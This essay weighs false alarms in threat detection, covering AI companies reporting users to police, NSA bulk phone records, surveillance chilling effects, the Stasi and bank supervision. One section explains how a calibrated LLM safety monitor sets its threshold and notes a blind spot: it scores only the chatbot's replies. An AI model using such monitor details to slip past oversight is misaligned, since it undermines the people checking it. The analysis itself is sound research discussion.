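Anthropic's transparency page gives no rule for reporting users to police over violence and no count of such reports. Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, describes two reports to police within six weeks, with no published threshold for either. Local journalists found at least nine police reports this year about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five of the threats were in Claude conversations, and the company reported users even when its own security staff doubted the danger, according to The San Francisco Focal's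 *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026). A company has more reason to report a user on weak evidence when it is the target than when strangers are at risk, because it would itself suffer from a missed threat.

### Five thousand reports for each attacker

Suppose, as an illustration, that a company flags 10,000 accounts for violent content in a year and that two of them belong to future attackers. If it reports all of them, the police get 5,000 reports for each attacker. Now suppose reviewers can pick out the 200 most worrying accounts, and one of the two attackers is among them. Reporting only those 200 gives the police a much better list but misses the other attacker. To be sure of including that attacker, the company would have to report the other 9,800 accounts too.

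Whether to report the longer list depends on how much harm a wrong report does and how often a correct one lets the police stop an attack. Suppose each attack would kill eight people, preventing a death is worth $10 million, and police who receive a correct report stop one attack in ten. A correct report is then worth $8 million on average. Reporting the 200 accounts is justified if each wrong report does less than about $40,000 of harm, but reporting the other 9,800 is justified only if each wrong report does less than about $800.

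If each report takes ten hours of police work at $50 an hour, police time costs $500 of the $800, leaving $300 for the harm to the user. The whole list would keep nearly 60 officers busy full time for a year. Under these assumptions, the shorter list is easy to defend, but the longer one is justified only if wrong reports do almost no harm to the people reported.

Some wrong reports will do little harm, because an officer will check the records and close the file. Others will send armed police to the home of someone in a mental health crisis, or reveal to a person's family or employer what they wrote in private. The average harm per wrong report could easily exceed $300.

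The best argument for a lower threshold is that the police know things the company does not. They can check for earlier incidents and gun licences, speak to relatives, and in some places ask a court to remove weapons. Suppose police records contain an earlier warning about half of future attackers but only 2 per cent of other flagged users. Checking the records would narrow the 10,000 reports to about 201 people, one of them an attacker. A report about Van Rootselaar would have gone to a police force that already knew about the fire.

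A company that bans a user without telling the police may also lose track of the danger it noticed, because the user can open another account or go to a competitor. Van Rootselaar did open another account, and according to OpenAI she later wrote that she would switch to a different AI model.

The main arguments for a higher threshold concern the number of reports and how users would respond. Too many reports take officers away from stronger leads. Users who expect a chatbot to report them may also stop discussing violent thoughts with it, including users who are frightened by those thoughts and want help. Geist, a law professor, would rather companies be more open about their rules than report more users to the police.

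Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a tiny review team that cannot keep up with the disturbing messages. If OpenAI lowered the threshold for flagging messages without adding reviewers, the team would have less time for each case.

### Judging a missed threat without hindsight

After an attack, people tend to see warnings in what the attacker wrote. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, LaBine and LaBine (1996) asked volunteers to judge how a therapist had handled a potentially dangerous patient. Volunteers who learned that the patient had later become violent were more likely than others to call the same actions negligent.

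It would be fairer to judge OpenAI by how many other accounts looked at least as dangerous in June 2025. If there were 20, its threshold for telling the police was almost certainly too high. If there were 20,000, its decision would be much easier to defend, because any rule that led it to report Van Rootselaar would also have led it to report thousands of people who never hurt anyone.

The comparison should use only what reviewers could have seen at the time, which excludes the second account and everything she wrote after the ban. OpenAI has stated in court that ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. These numbers may include months of later conversations, and it is hard to tell how alarming they are without knowing how many other users received as many refusals.

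The reported debate among staff is some evidence that the account stood out, because reviewers could hardly debate every violent conversation. The evidence is weaker if they also debated many other accounts and then left them alone.

O'Leary's assurance that the new criteria would have caught the account has a similar weakness. The criteria leave room for judgement, and anyone applying them in February 2026 knew what had happened. OpenAI could test them by mixing her account, without the name, with a large sample of others banned for violence that month, and asking reviewers who did not recognise the case to decide which ones to refer to the police. The criteria would look good if the reviewers chose her account and 1 per cent of the others, but would be little better than reporting everyone if they also chose half of the others.

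The lawsuits are unlikely to provide this comparison. On 3 December a federal judge refused to keep all of Van Rootselaar's conversations secret, so the public will be able to read many of them. But it won't see the conversations of similar users who didn't go on to harm anyone.

### A therapist's duty to protect

OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the Tumbler Ridge lawsuits. It argues that it does not have the special duty that psychotherapists have to warn when a patient seriously threatens an identifiable person. IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026) reports that OpenAI filed the request weeks before a less redacted version became public on 7 December. The company has used a similar defence in a suit over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

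The therapist's duty goes back to *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar, a student at Berkeley, told a university psychologist that he was going to kill a young woman. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain him. They questioned him, found him rational and let him go. About two months later he killed the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, whom nobody had warned. The court ruled that a therapist who recognises, or should recognise, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person. This can mean warning the victim, calling the police or taking other steps.

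The police received a report about Poddar, but it did not save Tarasoff. Warning her might have worked better, though that requires a known victim, such as the Florida analyst's former girlfriend. When a user describes shootings without naming a place or person, the police can assess the user but don't know whom to protect.

A therapist sees a limited number of patients, knows who they are and can question them again. An AI company has text from hundreds of millions of strangers, some of whom are making up stories. Unlike a therapist, though, the company has a complete record of what each user wrote, and it can have several experts read it. Both could meet a duty to act on a serious threat against an identifiable person, but a duty to predict violence from ambiguous conversations would be much harder for an AI company to meet.

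*Doing Their Duty* (Edwards, 2014) compared US states that adopted duty-to-warn laws for therapists at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty raised homicides by 5 per cent. This could happen if patients who fear a report avoid treatment or hide their thoughts, or if therapists avoid dangerous patients. The estimate is surprisingly large, since only a small share of killers are likely to have been in therapy. Crime rates also differed between states for many other reasons. The study is still a reason not to assume that a duty to warn saves lives.

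If courts make AI companies pay for missed attacks but never for wrong reports, the companies will have the same reason as banks to report defensively. Besides seeking damages, British Columbia has asked the court to order changes in how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The province's attorney general has also asked the federal government to amend the Criminal Code to make AI accountable, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. attorney general seeks Criminal Code change* (2026). A rule that protected companies for reasonable decisions, whether or not they reported, would distort their judgement less than a penalty only for failing to report.

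### Setting a monitor's false-alarm rate in advance

Engineers can at least control how many harmless conversations a monitor flags. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) studies a monitor that repeatedly estimates how likely a chatbot's output is to be safe as the chatbot writes, and raises an alarm the first time the estimate falls below a threshold.

To set the threshold, one collects conversations known to be safe and notes the lowest score in each. Suppose there are 999 of them and the permitted false-alarm rate is 1 per cent. The threshold should then flag at most nine. A new safe conversation is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 1,000, so the chance that its lowest score is among the bottom ten is 1 in 100. In general, the threshold must satisfy

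(safe examples flagged + 1) / (safe examples + 1) ≤ permitted false-alarm rate

This works even if the score is poor, as long as new conversations resemble the examples. The guarantee holds on average over the sets of examples a company might have drawn, and a stricter version holds for nearly every set. But lower false alarm rates require more data, and capping the rate at one in a million would require at least 999,999 safe examples.

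Under the cap, the detection rate depends on the quality of the score. When Schirmer and colleagues used a scoring model trained for the task, the monitor caught almost all harmful outputs in one data set. When they used a general safety model on conversations in which testers tried to provoke harmful replies, the monitor caught fewer than 80 per cent.

A calibrated threshold helps a company plan how many conversations its reviewers will have to read, but the company still has to decide when to call the police. With the false-alarm rate capped at 1 per cent, 100 million harmless conversations could cause a million false alarms. The company can't tell from the cap how many real threats the monitor will also flag, or how much harm a wrong report would do. Another limitation is that this monitor judges the chatbot's replies. If ChatGPT refuses to help plan a shooting, its reply is safe, so a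 user who is refused 1,800 times might never set off an alarm.

A company could calibrate a monitor of users in much the same way. Since so few users become attackers, it could treat nearly all past accounts as safe examples, and so would know fairly precisely how many harmless people the monitor flagged. But it would have only a handful of known attackers from which to estimate the detection rate, so it would have very little idea how many attackers the monitor missed.

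## Searching everyone's phone records for terrorists

An AI company can look for dangerous people only among its own users. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications for the government, began collecting records of telephone calls across the United States, hoping to find terrorists among some 300 million people. The programme stayed secret until June 2013, when Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor, gave documents about it to the press.

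### From one number to 400,000

The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent agency within the US government, investigated the programme after the disclosures. According to its *Report on the Telephone Records Program Conducted under Section 215* (2014), a special court that meets in secret ordered certain telephone companies to send the NSA their new call records every day, and renewed the order about every 90 days. Each record contained the two numbers, the date and time, and the length of the call, but not what people said, their names or the location of a mobile phone. The NSA kept the records for five years.

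A search began with a "seed", usually a telephone number. Before the search, one of 22 designated officials had to find a "reasonable, articulable suspicion" that the number was associated with a terrorist organisation. An intelligence report that someone had emailed a known terrorist about an attack, plus a second report giving the sender's telephone number, would be enough. An analyst could then see every number in contact with the seed (the first hop), every number in contact with those (the second hop) and every number in contact with the second-hop numbers (the third hop).

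If every number has 75 new contacts, the first hop reaches 75 numbers, the second 75 × 75 = 5,625 and the third about 422,000. The NSA used around 300 seeds in 2012. From that year it was also allowed to run the searches automatically and put the results in a separate store. The board estimated that this store would have held records involving more than 120 million numbers. Analysts could search it without any suspicion about the number they typed in.

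The estimate of 120 million assumes that no two seeds share contacts, which is unrealistic. But 75 contacts per number may be too few. *Evaluating the Privacy Properties of Telephone Metadata* (Mayer, Mutchler and Mitchell, 2016) estimated from several hundred volunteers' call records that two hops from a single seed would reach about 25,000 people.

Analysts looked at very few of these records. Elisebeth Collins Cook, a board member who dissented from parts of the report, wrote that anyone saw information about less than 0.0001 per cent of individuals. In a country of 300 million, that is fewer than 300 people, about the number of seeds in a year. The figure therefore probably leaves out most of the contacts whose records analysts were free to open.

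When a number looked interesting, the NSA reported it to the FBI or another agency. Between May 2006 and May 2009 it sent 277 reports containing about 2,900 numbers. The Washington Post reported in February 2014 that the NSA was by then collecting less than 30 per cent of American call records, because it had not kept up with the growth of mobile phones.

### The narrower programme of 2015 to 2019

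Congress ended bulk collection with the USA Freedom Act of 2015. From then on the records stayed with the telephone companies. The NSA had to get the court's approval for each seed, and the companies sent back the records within two hops of it.

The narrower programme still reached a great many people. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, counted 40 targets and 534 million call records in 2017. In 2018 it counted 11 targets and 434 million records, which involved about 19 million different phone numbers. The record counts include duplicates, since two companies may report the same call, but there were still about 1.8 million phone numbers for each target.

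In 2018 the NSA deleted all the records it had received since 2015, because companies had sent some it had no right to have. It stopped the programme early in 2019, and the legal authority expired in March 2020.

The oversight board also reported on this version, in 2020. The programme had cost about $100 million over four years and led to 15 intelligence reports. Only two of them contained information the FBI did not already have. The FBI looked into a person after one of these reports and took no further action, and it opened an investigation after the other.

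### What bulk collection achieved

The intelligence agencies gave the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board 12 cases in which bulk phone records had contributed to a success. The board found no case, among these or elsewhere, in which the programme had made a concrete difference to an investigation of a threat to the United States. In five of the 12, the records only helped to show that a foreign plot had no American connection. In most of the others, they repeated what the FBI had learned in other ways.

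The best-known case was a plot to bomb the New York subway in 2009. The NSA discovered it by intercepting emails to an al-Qaeda courier in Pakistan. Phone records later supplied a previously unknown phone number for a conspirator the FBI had already identified.

The programme arguably identified one unknown suspect in seven years, a man in San Diego named Basaaly Moalin. In 2007 the NSA told the FBI about an indirect link between a number in Somalia and one that turned out to be his. The FBI reopened an old investigation, and in 2013 a jury convicted him and three others of supporting the Somali group al-Shabaab. They had sent the group money ($10,900, according to Justia's *United States v. Moalin* (2020)), and nobody accused them of planning an attack.

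A later court ruling made even this success look smaller. In *United States v. Moalin* (2020), the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the convictions but held that the collection had gone beyond what Congress authorised. The judges had read the classified record and concluded that the phone records had not tainted the evidence at trial. They added that any public statements by officials that suggested otherwise were inconsistent with that record.

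The government's main defence was that the programme could have prevented the attacks of September 2001. In early 2000 the NSA was listening to calls between an al-Qaeda safe house in Yemen and a man called Khalid. It did not know that he was Khalid al-Mihdhar, a future hijacker, or that he was calling from San Diego. Call records would have shown the San Diego number. The board replied that the NSA already had the number in Yemen, so the government could have asked telephone companies for records of calls to that number alone. The CIA also knew that al-Mihdhar had a US visa, but it had not told the FBI.

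Rachel Brand, the other dissenter, judged the programme's value by its possible use in a future emergency. She argued that analysts who can search several companies' records at once might stop an attack that a slower search would miss, even if the programme had not yet done so. Cook added that investigators benefit from ruling out false leads and checking what other sources tell them.

Critics usually give Brand's argument too little weight. Even if the programme could stop an attack every ten years or so, it would be unsurprising for it to stop none in seven. If preventing a death is again worth $10 million, an attack like that of September 2001, which killed almost 3,000 people, does at least $30 billion of harm. A programme that costs $25 million a year, as the narrower one did, would pay for itself by preventing one such attack every 1,200 years, if the budget were its only cost.

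The programme should be judged, however, by what it adds to the other tools. The agencies chose the 12 cases themselves, and the board saw little sign that ordinary requests for particular numbers would have failed in any of them. It voted three to two to end bulk collection. The two dissenters, Brand and Cook, wanted to keep it but agreed that the NSA should drop the third hop and delete records sooner.

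### Looking for patterns and following links

Other proposals after 2001 would have searched for terrorists without starting from a suspect. A computer would look through purchases, travel and communications for combinations typical of someone planning an attack. Jeff Jonas, a data scientist at IBM, and Jim Harper, an analyst at the Cato Institute, argued in *Effective Counterterrorism and the Limited Role of Predictive Data Mining* (2006) that this cannot work.

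They argue first that when a threat is rare, even a very accurate test mostly flags innocent people. In testimony to the Senate, Harper (2007) stressed that these people would come under investigation for entirely lawful behaviour. They also argue that there is no reliable pattern from which to build the test. A bank can learn to recognise card fraud because it sees thousands of cases, many of them similar, but major terrorist attacks are few and differ in their planning and execution.

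The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reached a similar view in 2008 after a two-year study, *Protecting Individual Privacy in the Struggle Against Terrorists*. Its committee accepted that such methods work well against consumer fraud, but thought that detecting and preventing terrorist attacks was much harder and that success "may not be possible at all". The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board quotes this passage.

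Supporters of these searches had an answer to the first part. Jensen, Rattigan and Blau (2003), in *Information Awareness*, objected that critics imagined a single test that judges each person separately. They simulated a system that ranks people, uses the connections between them and gathers more data only on those who look suspicious. This system was substantially more accurate than a single test and intruded on fewer people. Taipale (2007) told the Senate that counterterrorism needed predictive tools and that good design could protect privacy. Neither answer addresses the shortage of past attacks. Researchers decide what terrorists look like in a simulation, but a real agency would have hardly any cases from which to estimate its detection rate.

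A search that follows links from a known suspect needs much less knowledge of what terrorists look like and starts from a much higher base rate. Abbott Analytics (2010), a data-mining consultant's blog, makes this point and quotes an NSA data miner who expected to be wrong 99 per cent of the time. The data miner said that being right in 1 per cent of cases "is far better than 1 in 100 million".

The next table uses invented numbers to show the size of the difference. There are 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people. A test based on behaviour detects 90 per cent of terrorists and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. The known suspect has 75 contacts, each of whom has 75 more, and so on. There is one undiscovered terrorist among the direct contacts, one in the second hop and two in the third.

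| People tested | Number of people | Undiscovered terrorists | Expected false alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 300 million | 1,000 | about 3 million | 1 in 3,300 |
| First hop from the suspect | 75 | 1 | 0.7 | about 1 in 2 |
| Second hop | 5,625 | 1 | 56 | 1 in 63 |
| Third hop | about 422,000 | 2 | about 4,200 | 1 in 2,300 |

Every row uses the same test, so by Bayes' rule the odds that an alert is correct rise in proportion to the base rate. Among direct contacts, both are about 4,000 times higher than in the population. At the second hop they are about 50 times higher, and at the third they are only slightly higher, because a group of 422,000 people is close to a random sample of the country. Dropping the third hop, as recommended, would therefore lose very little.

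In 2009 the inspectors general of five agencies reported on the surveillance that President George W. Bush had authorised, which included the collection of bulk phone records. The government released most of their report in 2015. The FBI had examined a sample of the tips it received from this surveillance between 2001 and 2004, and judged that 1.2 per cent had made a significant contribution, such as identifying a terrorist or finding a possible informant. That precision is close to the data miner's guess and respectable for so rare a threat, although agents complained to the New York Times in 2006 that the tips kept leading them to innocent people.

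Following links from known suspects misses anyone whose calls don't connect them to one, such as someone who plans an attack alone or talks to accomplices only in person. The Oversight Board noted that the bulk programme gave no advance notice of three attempted attacks: the subway plot, the Christmas Day attempt to blow up an airliner, and the Times Square car bomb.

Jonas and Harper favoured searches that start from a suspect, and wanted agencies to get better at finding and combining information about specific suspects, so the case for links is not really a reply to them. The hijackers of September 2001, two of whom were already known to the CIA, were an obvious example. A passage quoted in Technology Liberation Front's *Finding Suspects Isn't the Problem* (2006) describes how the hijackers lived together, shared post boxes and frequent-flyer numbers, and booked flights with the same credit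 cards.

The National Research Council's doubts, which the board cites against the NSA's programme, apply to it only in part, because the NSA said that it did not search phone records for patterns. The rules did, however, allow "the full range" of analytic methods on records in the separate store. The better objection is that an agency can follow links without holding a copy of everyone's records. It can ask the companies for the suspect's calls, choose the contacts that look interesting and ask for those contacts' calls. This takes longer, and companies may have deleted older records.

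### What people stopped reading

If a wasted tip costs the FBI $1,000 of an agent's time, a useful one costs about $80,000, which is cheap if it helps to stop an attack. The greater harm may be to people who never cause an alert. The board expected a chilling effect, in which people would give up lawful conversations because they were watched. It thought journalists' sources and members of controversial groups would be most affected, but it offered no measurements. Cook objected that these fears concerned a more intrusive programme that did not exist.

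The disclosures of June 2013 gave researchers a way to measure the effect, because most people learned only then of surveillance that had been going on for years. For *Chilling Effects* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathon Penney chose 48 English Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism, such as "car bomb" and "Taliban". He based the selection on a list of words that the Department of Homeland Security watched for on social media. He then counted the articles' views in each month from January 2012 to August 2014.

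The method, an interrupted time series, fits one straight line to the months before an event and another to the months after it:

views = a + b × month + c × (1 after June 2013, otherwise 0) + d × months since June 2013

Here c measures the sudden change and d measures the change in the trend. Penney found both changes. Views fell by about 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the measure, and a rising trend became a falling one. Articles on less sensitive subjects did not show the same drop.

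Fear of surveillance may not explain all of this large fall. Two bombs had exploded at the Boston Marathon in April 2013, and interest in terrorism would have faded by the summer anyway. Wikipedia's public counts for those years also left out its mobile site, so readers who switched to their phones would appear to have stopped reading. The comparison articles help account for the switch to phones but not for the bombing, which affected articles about terrorism most. The counts also combine readers from all over the world, and 32 monthly totals are few for estimating two lines.

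Alex Marthews and Catherine Tucker used data that allowed a better comparison. *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, first released in 2014, covers 282 Google search terms in the United States and ten other countries. They asked paid volunteers to rate how likely each term was to get someone into trouble with the US government, and how embarrassing it would be if friends or family found out. They then compared how searches for sensitive and harmless terms changed after June 2013.

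Searches for the terms that volunteers rated most likely to cause trouble with the government fell by about 5 per cent. In other countries, searches for personally sensitive terms fell as well. This second fall would be more worrying if it includes people looking up their symptoms, since they may then go without medical information. Google publishes only an index of each term's popularity relative to all searches, based on a sample, so nobody can convert the 5 per cent into a number of people or searches. The volunteers rated the terms after the disclosures, so news reports may have influenced which ones they considered risky.

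The difference between 5 per cent and 20 to 30 per cent is a reason to treat the larger figure with caution. Sören Preibusch, then at Microsoft Research, studied searches and the use of privacy tools. In *Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* (2015), he concluded that public interest faded quickly and that behaviour hardly changed. His results can be consistent with the other two studies, because avoiding a subject takes no effort while learning to use a privacy tool does. But they count against the idea that the disclosures frightened a large part of the public for long.

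Surveys suggest a moderate effect. In a Pew Research Center survey published in 2015, 13 per cent of Americans who had heard of the surveillance said they now avoided certain words online. In a later survey by Penney of about 1,200 American internet users, 62 per cent said government surveillance would make them less likely to speak or write about certain topics. This is weaker evidence, because people often overestimate how much they will change their behaviour.

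None of these studies isolates the effect of the phone-records programme. Newspapers disclosed it in the same week as PRISM, through which the NSA obtained emails and other content from internet companies. Someone worried about a web search was presumably thinking of PRISM. The studies also measure a reaction to publicity, since people can't be deterred by a programme they don't know about. That may tempt governments to keep surveillance secret, but the effect then comes all at once when somebody reveals it.

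### Where the Stasi had more informers

The best data on the effects of surveillance over decades come from East Germany, a dictatorship of 16 million people. In 1989 its secret police, the Stasi, had about 90,000 staff and well over 150,000 unofficial informers, who reported on colleagues, neighbours and sometimes their own families. In *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance*, Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch (2021) asked whether places with more informers in the 1980s were worse off after German reunification in 1990.

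The Stasi may have recruited more informers where people already distrusted the government, so a simple comparison of counties could mislead. Lichter and colleagues therefore compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of a district border. Each district had its own Stasi head office, and some offices recruited more heavily than others, so two very similar counties could have different numbers of informers. The study uses only the part of the difference in informer numbers that comes from the district.

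People in counties with more informers trusted strangers and political institutions less, long after the Stasi had gone. They also had lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment. Lichter and colleagues describe the economic effects as substantial and long-lasting. Their 2015 working paper also reported fewer patents and larger population losses.

The design is good, but it depends on the districts differing only in how heavily they spied. The same borders also divided the Communist Party's regional organisations and much of the economic administration, so a harsh or incompetent district leadership could have done damage in other ways. There were only 15 districts, which limits the number of independent comparisons. From 1992, people could also read their Stasi files and find out who had informed on them, so some of the distrust may come from what they learned rather than from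 the spying itself.

In *Does State Repression Spark Protests?*, Hager and Krakowski (2022) found that communities in communist Poland with more secret police officers had less sabotage but more protests. They argue that surveillance made people angry and led them to show each other their political loyalties.

The German result applies only in part to surveillance under law. East Germans who said the wrong thing could lose a job, a university place or their freedom, and no independent court would help them. An American whose number appeared in an NSA database ran a very small risk of any consequence. The Stasi also worked through people its targets knew, which gave those targets good reason to distrust others in a way that a database does not. The size of the German effects therefore can't be used to estimate the harm done by the phone-records programme, which was probably far smaller for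 each person.

Even a tiny harm to each person adds up when a programme watches everyone. If being watched were as bad for each of 300 million Americans as losing 10 cents a year, the total would be $30 million a year, more than the narrower programme's budget. Nobody has measured this harm well enough to say whether it is 10 cents, nothing or several dollars. It would also differ greatly between people, which an average would not show.

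The German evidence is more relevant where a democracy uses informers. After 2001 the New York police sent informers and plain-clothes officers into mosques, cafés and Muslim student groups. *Mapping Muslims* (2013), a report by civil rights groups, drew on interviews with several dozen Muslims in the area, who described avoiding political talk and suspecting that newcomers to their mosques were informers. The groups opposed the surveillance and did not choose their interviewees at random, so the report cannot show how common this behaviour was. A senior officer testified in 2012 that the work of the unit that mapped Muslim neighbourhoods had not led to any terrorism investigations in his six years in charge.

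## How close supervision changes the risks banks take

Banks that know examiners are watching them may avoid some loans, much as people who know a government is watching them may avoid some subjects. Supervisors want part of this effect, since they examine banks to make them take less risk. But banks may also avoid risks that would have benefited their customers and the economy. Danielsson and Uthemann warned about this chilling effect.

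### From a routine visit to a public order

In the United States, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises 986 banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits, supervises 2,700. These figures come from *Unsafe or Unsound Practices, Matters Requiring Attention* (2026), a rule from the two agencies that changed how their examiners work. The Federal Reserve supervises some banks and the companies that own banks. Very few banks fail in a typical year.

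According to *The Impact of Supervision on Bank Performance* (Hirtle, Kovner and Plosser, 2016), until the early 1990s examiners mostly judged the quality of a bank's loans on the date of a yearly visit. Today they also judge how well the bank measures and controls its risks, and they meet its managers often.

An examiner who finds a weakness can lower the bank's rating or issue a finding. The most common finding is a matter requiring attention (MRA), a confidential instruction to fix a particular problem, generally by a set date. The bank writes a plan, which supervisors approve and monitor. If the bank does too little, supervisors can issue a public order, impose a fine, or stop the bank from growing, paying dividends or buying other banks. The threshold for a public order is therefore higher than for an MRA.

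Nobody knows the error rates of these findings because, as with crisis warnings, a correct alert looks like a false alarm if the response prevents the problem.

Society wants banks to take some risk, because a bank that lent only to people certain to repay would turn away most new businesses. Danielsson (2024), in *Illusion of Control*, argues that financial regulation should aim for economic growth without too many costly crises, and that stability is only a means to that growth. However, a bank's managers and owners do not bear the full cost of its failure, which also hurts borrowers and other banks. Without supervision, they would take more risk than is good for everyone else.

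### Harmless projects that banks drop

A simple model shows how supervision can stop useful projects. A bank drops a harmless project when

gain to the bank < chance of a wrongful objection × cost of an objection

Suppose examiners wrongly object to 5 per cent of harmless projects, and an objection costs the bank $20 million in consultants, staff time and delay. The expected cost is $1 million per project, so the bank drops every harmless project worth less than that. Examiners cannot object to projects the bank has already dropped, so counts of false alarms omit these losses.

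The count can even fall as the losses grow. The table follows 100 harmless projects with gains spread evenly between zero and a maximum.

| Largest gain from a project | Projects dropped | Gains lost | Wrongful objections to the rest | Cost of those objections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 million | 10 | $5 million | 4.5 | $90 million |
| $2 million | 50 | $25 million | 2.5 | $50 million |
| $1 million | 100 | $50 million | 0 | 0 |

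In the last row the supervisor has a perfect record, because the banks have stopped trying anything new.

The projects a bank drops are the ones worth least to it, which limits the damage. But they may be worth much more to other people. A bank that would earn $500,000 from a loan has no reason to count the $3 million the borrower would have made with the money.

Supervision also deters banks from dangerous projects, a benefit that counts of threats caught leave out. If examiners object to 60 per cent of dangerous projects, the bank drops any that would earn it less than $12 million. To find out whether supervision does more good than harm, researchers therefore have to compare banks under closer and looser supervision.

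The $20 million figure is an illustration and is probably far too high for most banks. The OCC cites consultants' fees of $150 to $1,200 an hour. It expects its new, higher threshold for findings to save its banks more than $100 million a year, or about $100,000 each on average. The FDIC accepts that criticism from examiners may discourage banks from offering some products, but had no data to measure this effect.

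### Danielsson's case for diversity

Danielsson argues in *The paradox of perfect supervision* that supervision can make the financial system more fragile. Supervisors concentrate on what they can measure, such as daily movements in markets. The chance that a bank will fail or that a crisis will spread is much harder to measure, so precise figures give supervisors a false sense of control.

He also distinguishes exogenous risk, which comes from outside the financial system, from endogenous risk, which arises within it from the way banks and investors react to each other. An asteroid strike or a pandemic is an exogenous risk, and nothing a bank does makes it more likely.

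Daníelsson and colleagues show how much these reactions matter by comparing two losses. The stock market crash of October 1987 cost about $600 billion in the United States and had almost no effect on the wider economy. Subprime mortgages, loans to home buyers with poor credit, played a key role in the crisis of 2008. Even if half the borrowers had defaulted and lenders had recovered only half the money, the losses would have been under $250 billion. Yet the threat of such losses alone crippled the financial system, because nobody had prepared for them.

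A rule that is sensible for one bank can make such a reaction worse. Suppose a bank's capital, the part of its funding that belongs to its owners, must be at least 10 per cent of its assets. The bank has $100 billion of assets and $10 billion of capital. If the assets lose 2 per cent of their value, it has $98 billion of assets and $8 billion of capital. To get back to 10 per cent, it has to sell $18 billion of assets, leaving $80 billion. One bank can probably do this without moving prices much. But if every bank owns similar assets and follows the same rule, they all sell at once. If that lowers prices by another 2 per cent, each bank has to sell a further $14.4 billion.

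Danielsson's remedy is a more diverse financial system. He wants governments to license banks with different business models, regulate them differently and make it easier for new kinds of firm to enter the market. He would also give more weight to the judgement of experienced supervisors.

Supervisors can fairly reply that a larger safety margin can stop the chain of sales before it starts. A bank with $12 billion of capital would still be above 10 per cent after the same loss and would not have to sell anything. Danielsson objects that governments keep enlarging these margins at growing cost to society. Examiners also look at much more than daily figures, including how a bank is governed. The OCC and FDIC argue that banks make the whole system stronger when they deal with their most serious financial risks. Danielsson calls this kind of reasoning a fallacy of composition, since prudent banks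 can still all sell at once. He is right that a stronger system does not follow automatically, but a bank that has lost less money has less need to sell.

Diversity may also help less than Danielsson hopes. In his 2024 talk, he said that financial firms pursue profit on perhaps 999 days in 1,000 and care most about survival on the remaining day. On that day, very different banks may all want to sell the same assets for cash. Diversity would then help mainly by making all the banks less likely to reach that day together. In his essay, Danielsson argues from theory and does not estimate the size of this benefit.

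### Banks that receive more attention

Supervisors spend most of their time on banks that are large or already in trouble, so a simple comparison of closely and loosely supervised banks would be misleading. Hirtle and colleagues avoided this problem by matching banks that were among the largest in their Federal Reserve district with similar banks elsewhere that were not, and comparing their results. The Federal Reserve divides the country into 12 districts, and examiners spend more time on the largest banks in each than size, complexity and rating would explain. A bank among the largest in its district therefore gets more attention than a very similar bank in a district with many bigger ones.

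The banks that received more supervisory attention had a 15 to 25 per cent lower share of loans in serious arrears. Their earnings were also less volatile, and the reduction in risk was greater in downturns, when bank failures do the most damage. The estimates imply that 20 per cent more supervisory hours would cut the volatility of earnings by 9 to 10 per cent, making a bank safer by about as much as an extra 1.5 to 2 percentage points of capital would.

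These banks were no less profitable than the others, and their loans and assets did not grow significantly more slowly. These findings are the most direct evidence against the claim that closer supervision has a large social cost.

The study does not rule out a smaller drawback to close supervision. A 2016 summary in Liberty Street Economics reported that the lower risk of the banks' shares came with correspondingly lower returns, although the 2019 revision found no meaningful difference in returns. Hirtle and colleagues also could not fully measure competition, so the largest banks in a district may be safer partly because they have weaker rivals. More importantly, every bank in the study had examiners, so comparing the banks would not show whether supervision discourages a useful product equally at all of them.

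### Two supervisors for almost 500 thrifts

In 1983 an office move nearly ended the supervision of thrifts in one part of the United States. Thrifts, or savings and loan associations, traditionally took deposits and lent money to home buyers, but laws passed in 1980 and 1982 had just allowed them to make riskier property loans. In *The Effect of Bank Supervision on Risk Taking*, Kandrac and Schlusche (2018) used the move to study how thrifts behave with almost no supervision.

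The regional body that supervised thrifts in Arkansas, Louisiana, Mississippi, New Mexico and Texas moved from Little Rock to Dallas, mainly because Dallas was easier to reach. Of the 48 people in its supervision division, 37 resigned. Only two of those who stayed worked in the field, and they divided almost 500 thrifts between them. Later in the decade, three thrifts per supervisor was considered a normal maximum. The shortage lasted about two years.

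Kandrac and Schlusche compared federally chartered thrifts in the district with those operating under the same rules elsewhere. After the move, thrifts in the district increased the share of their assets in risky property investments by 3.5 to 5 percentage points more than the others did. By the end of 1985 the gap had grown to more than 7 points. It stopped growing in early 1986, when other districts lent it 250 supervisors and examiners for a six-week campaign.

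An extra 7 per cent of assets in risky property was dangerous for these firms because the average thrift's net worth was only about 3.5 per cent of its assets. Losing half of the extra investment would have wiped out that net worth. The thrifts in the district became more likely to fail. Supervisors were also slower to close the insolvent ones, which made the failures more expensive for taxpayers.

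Falling oil prices could also explain the added risk, since much of the region depended on oil. To test this, Kandrac and Schlusche compared thrifts in Arkansas with those in neighbouring Missouri, which was in another district. Neither state produced much oil, but the Arkansas thrifts still took more risk. Commercial banks in the affected district, which had a different supervisor from the thrifts, showed no similar change.

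This is strong evidence that supervision restrains risk, but it comes from one district and an extreme case. Thrift owners had little of their own money at stake, and the government insured most deposits, so a gamble could pay off for them even if it was bad for everyone else. A well-capitalised bank that loses one examiner would probably change much less.

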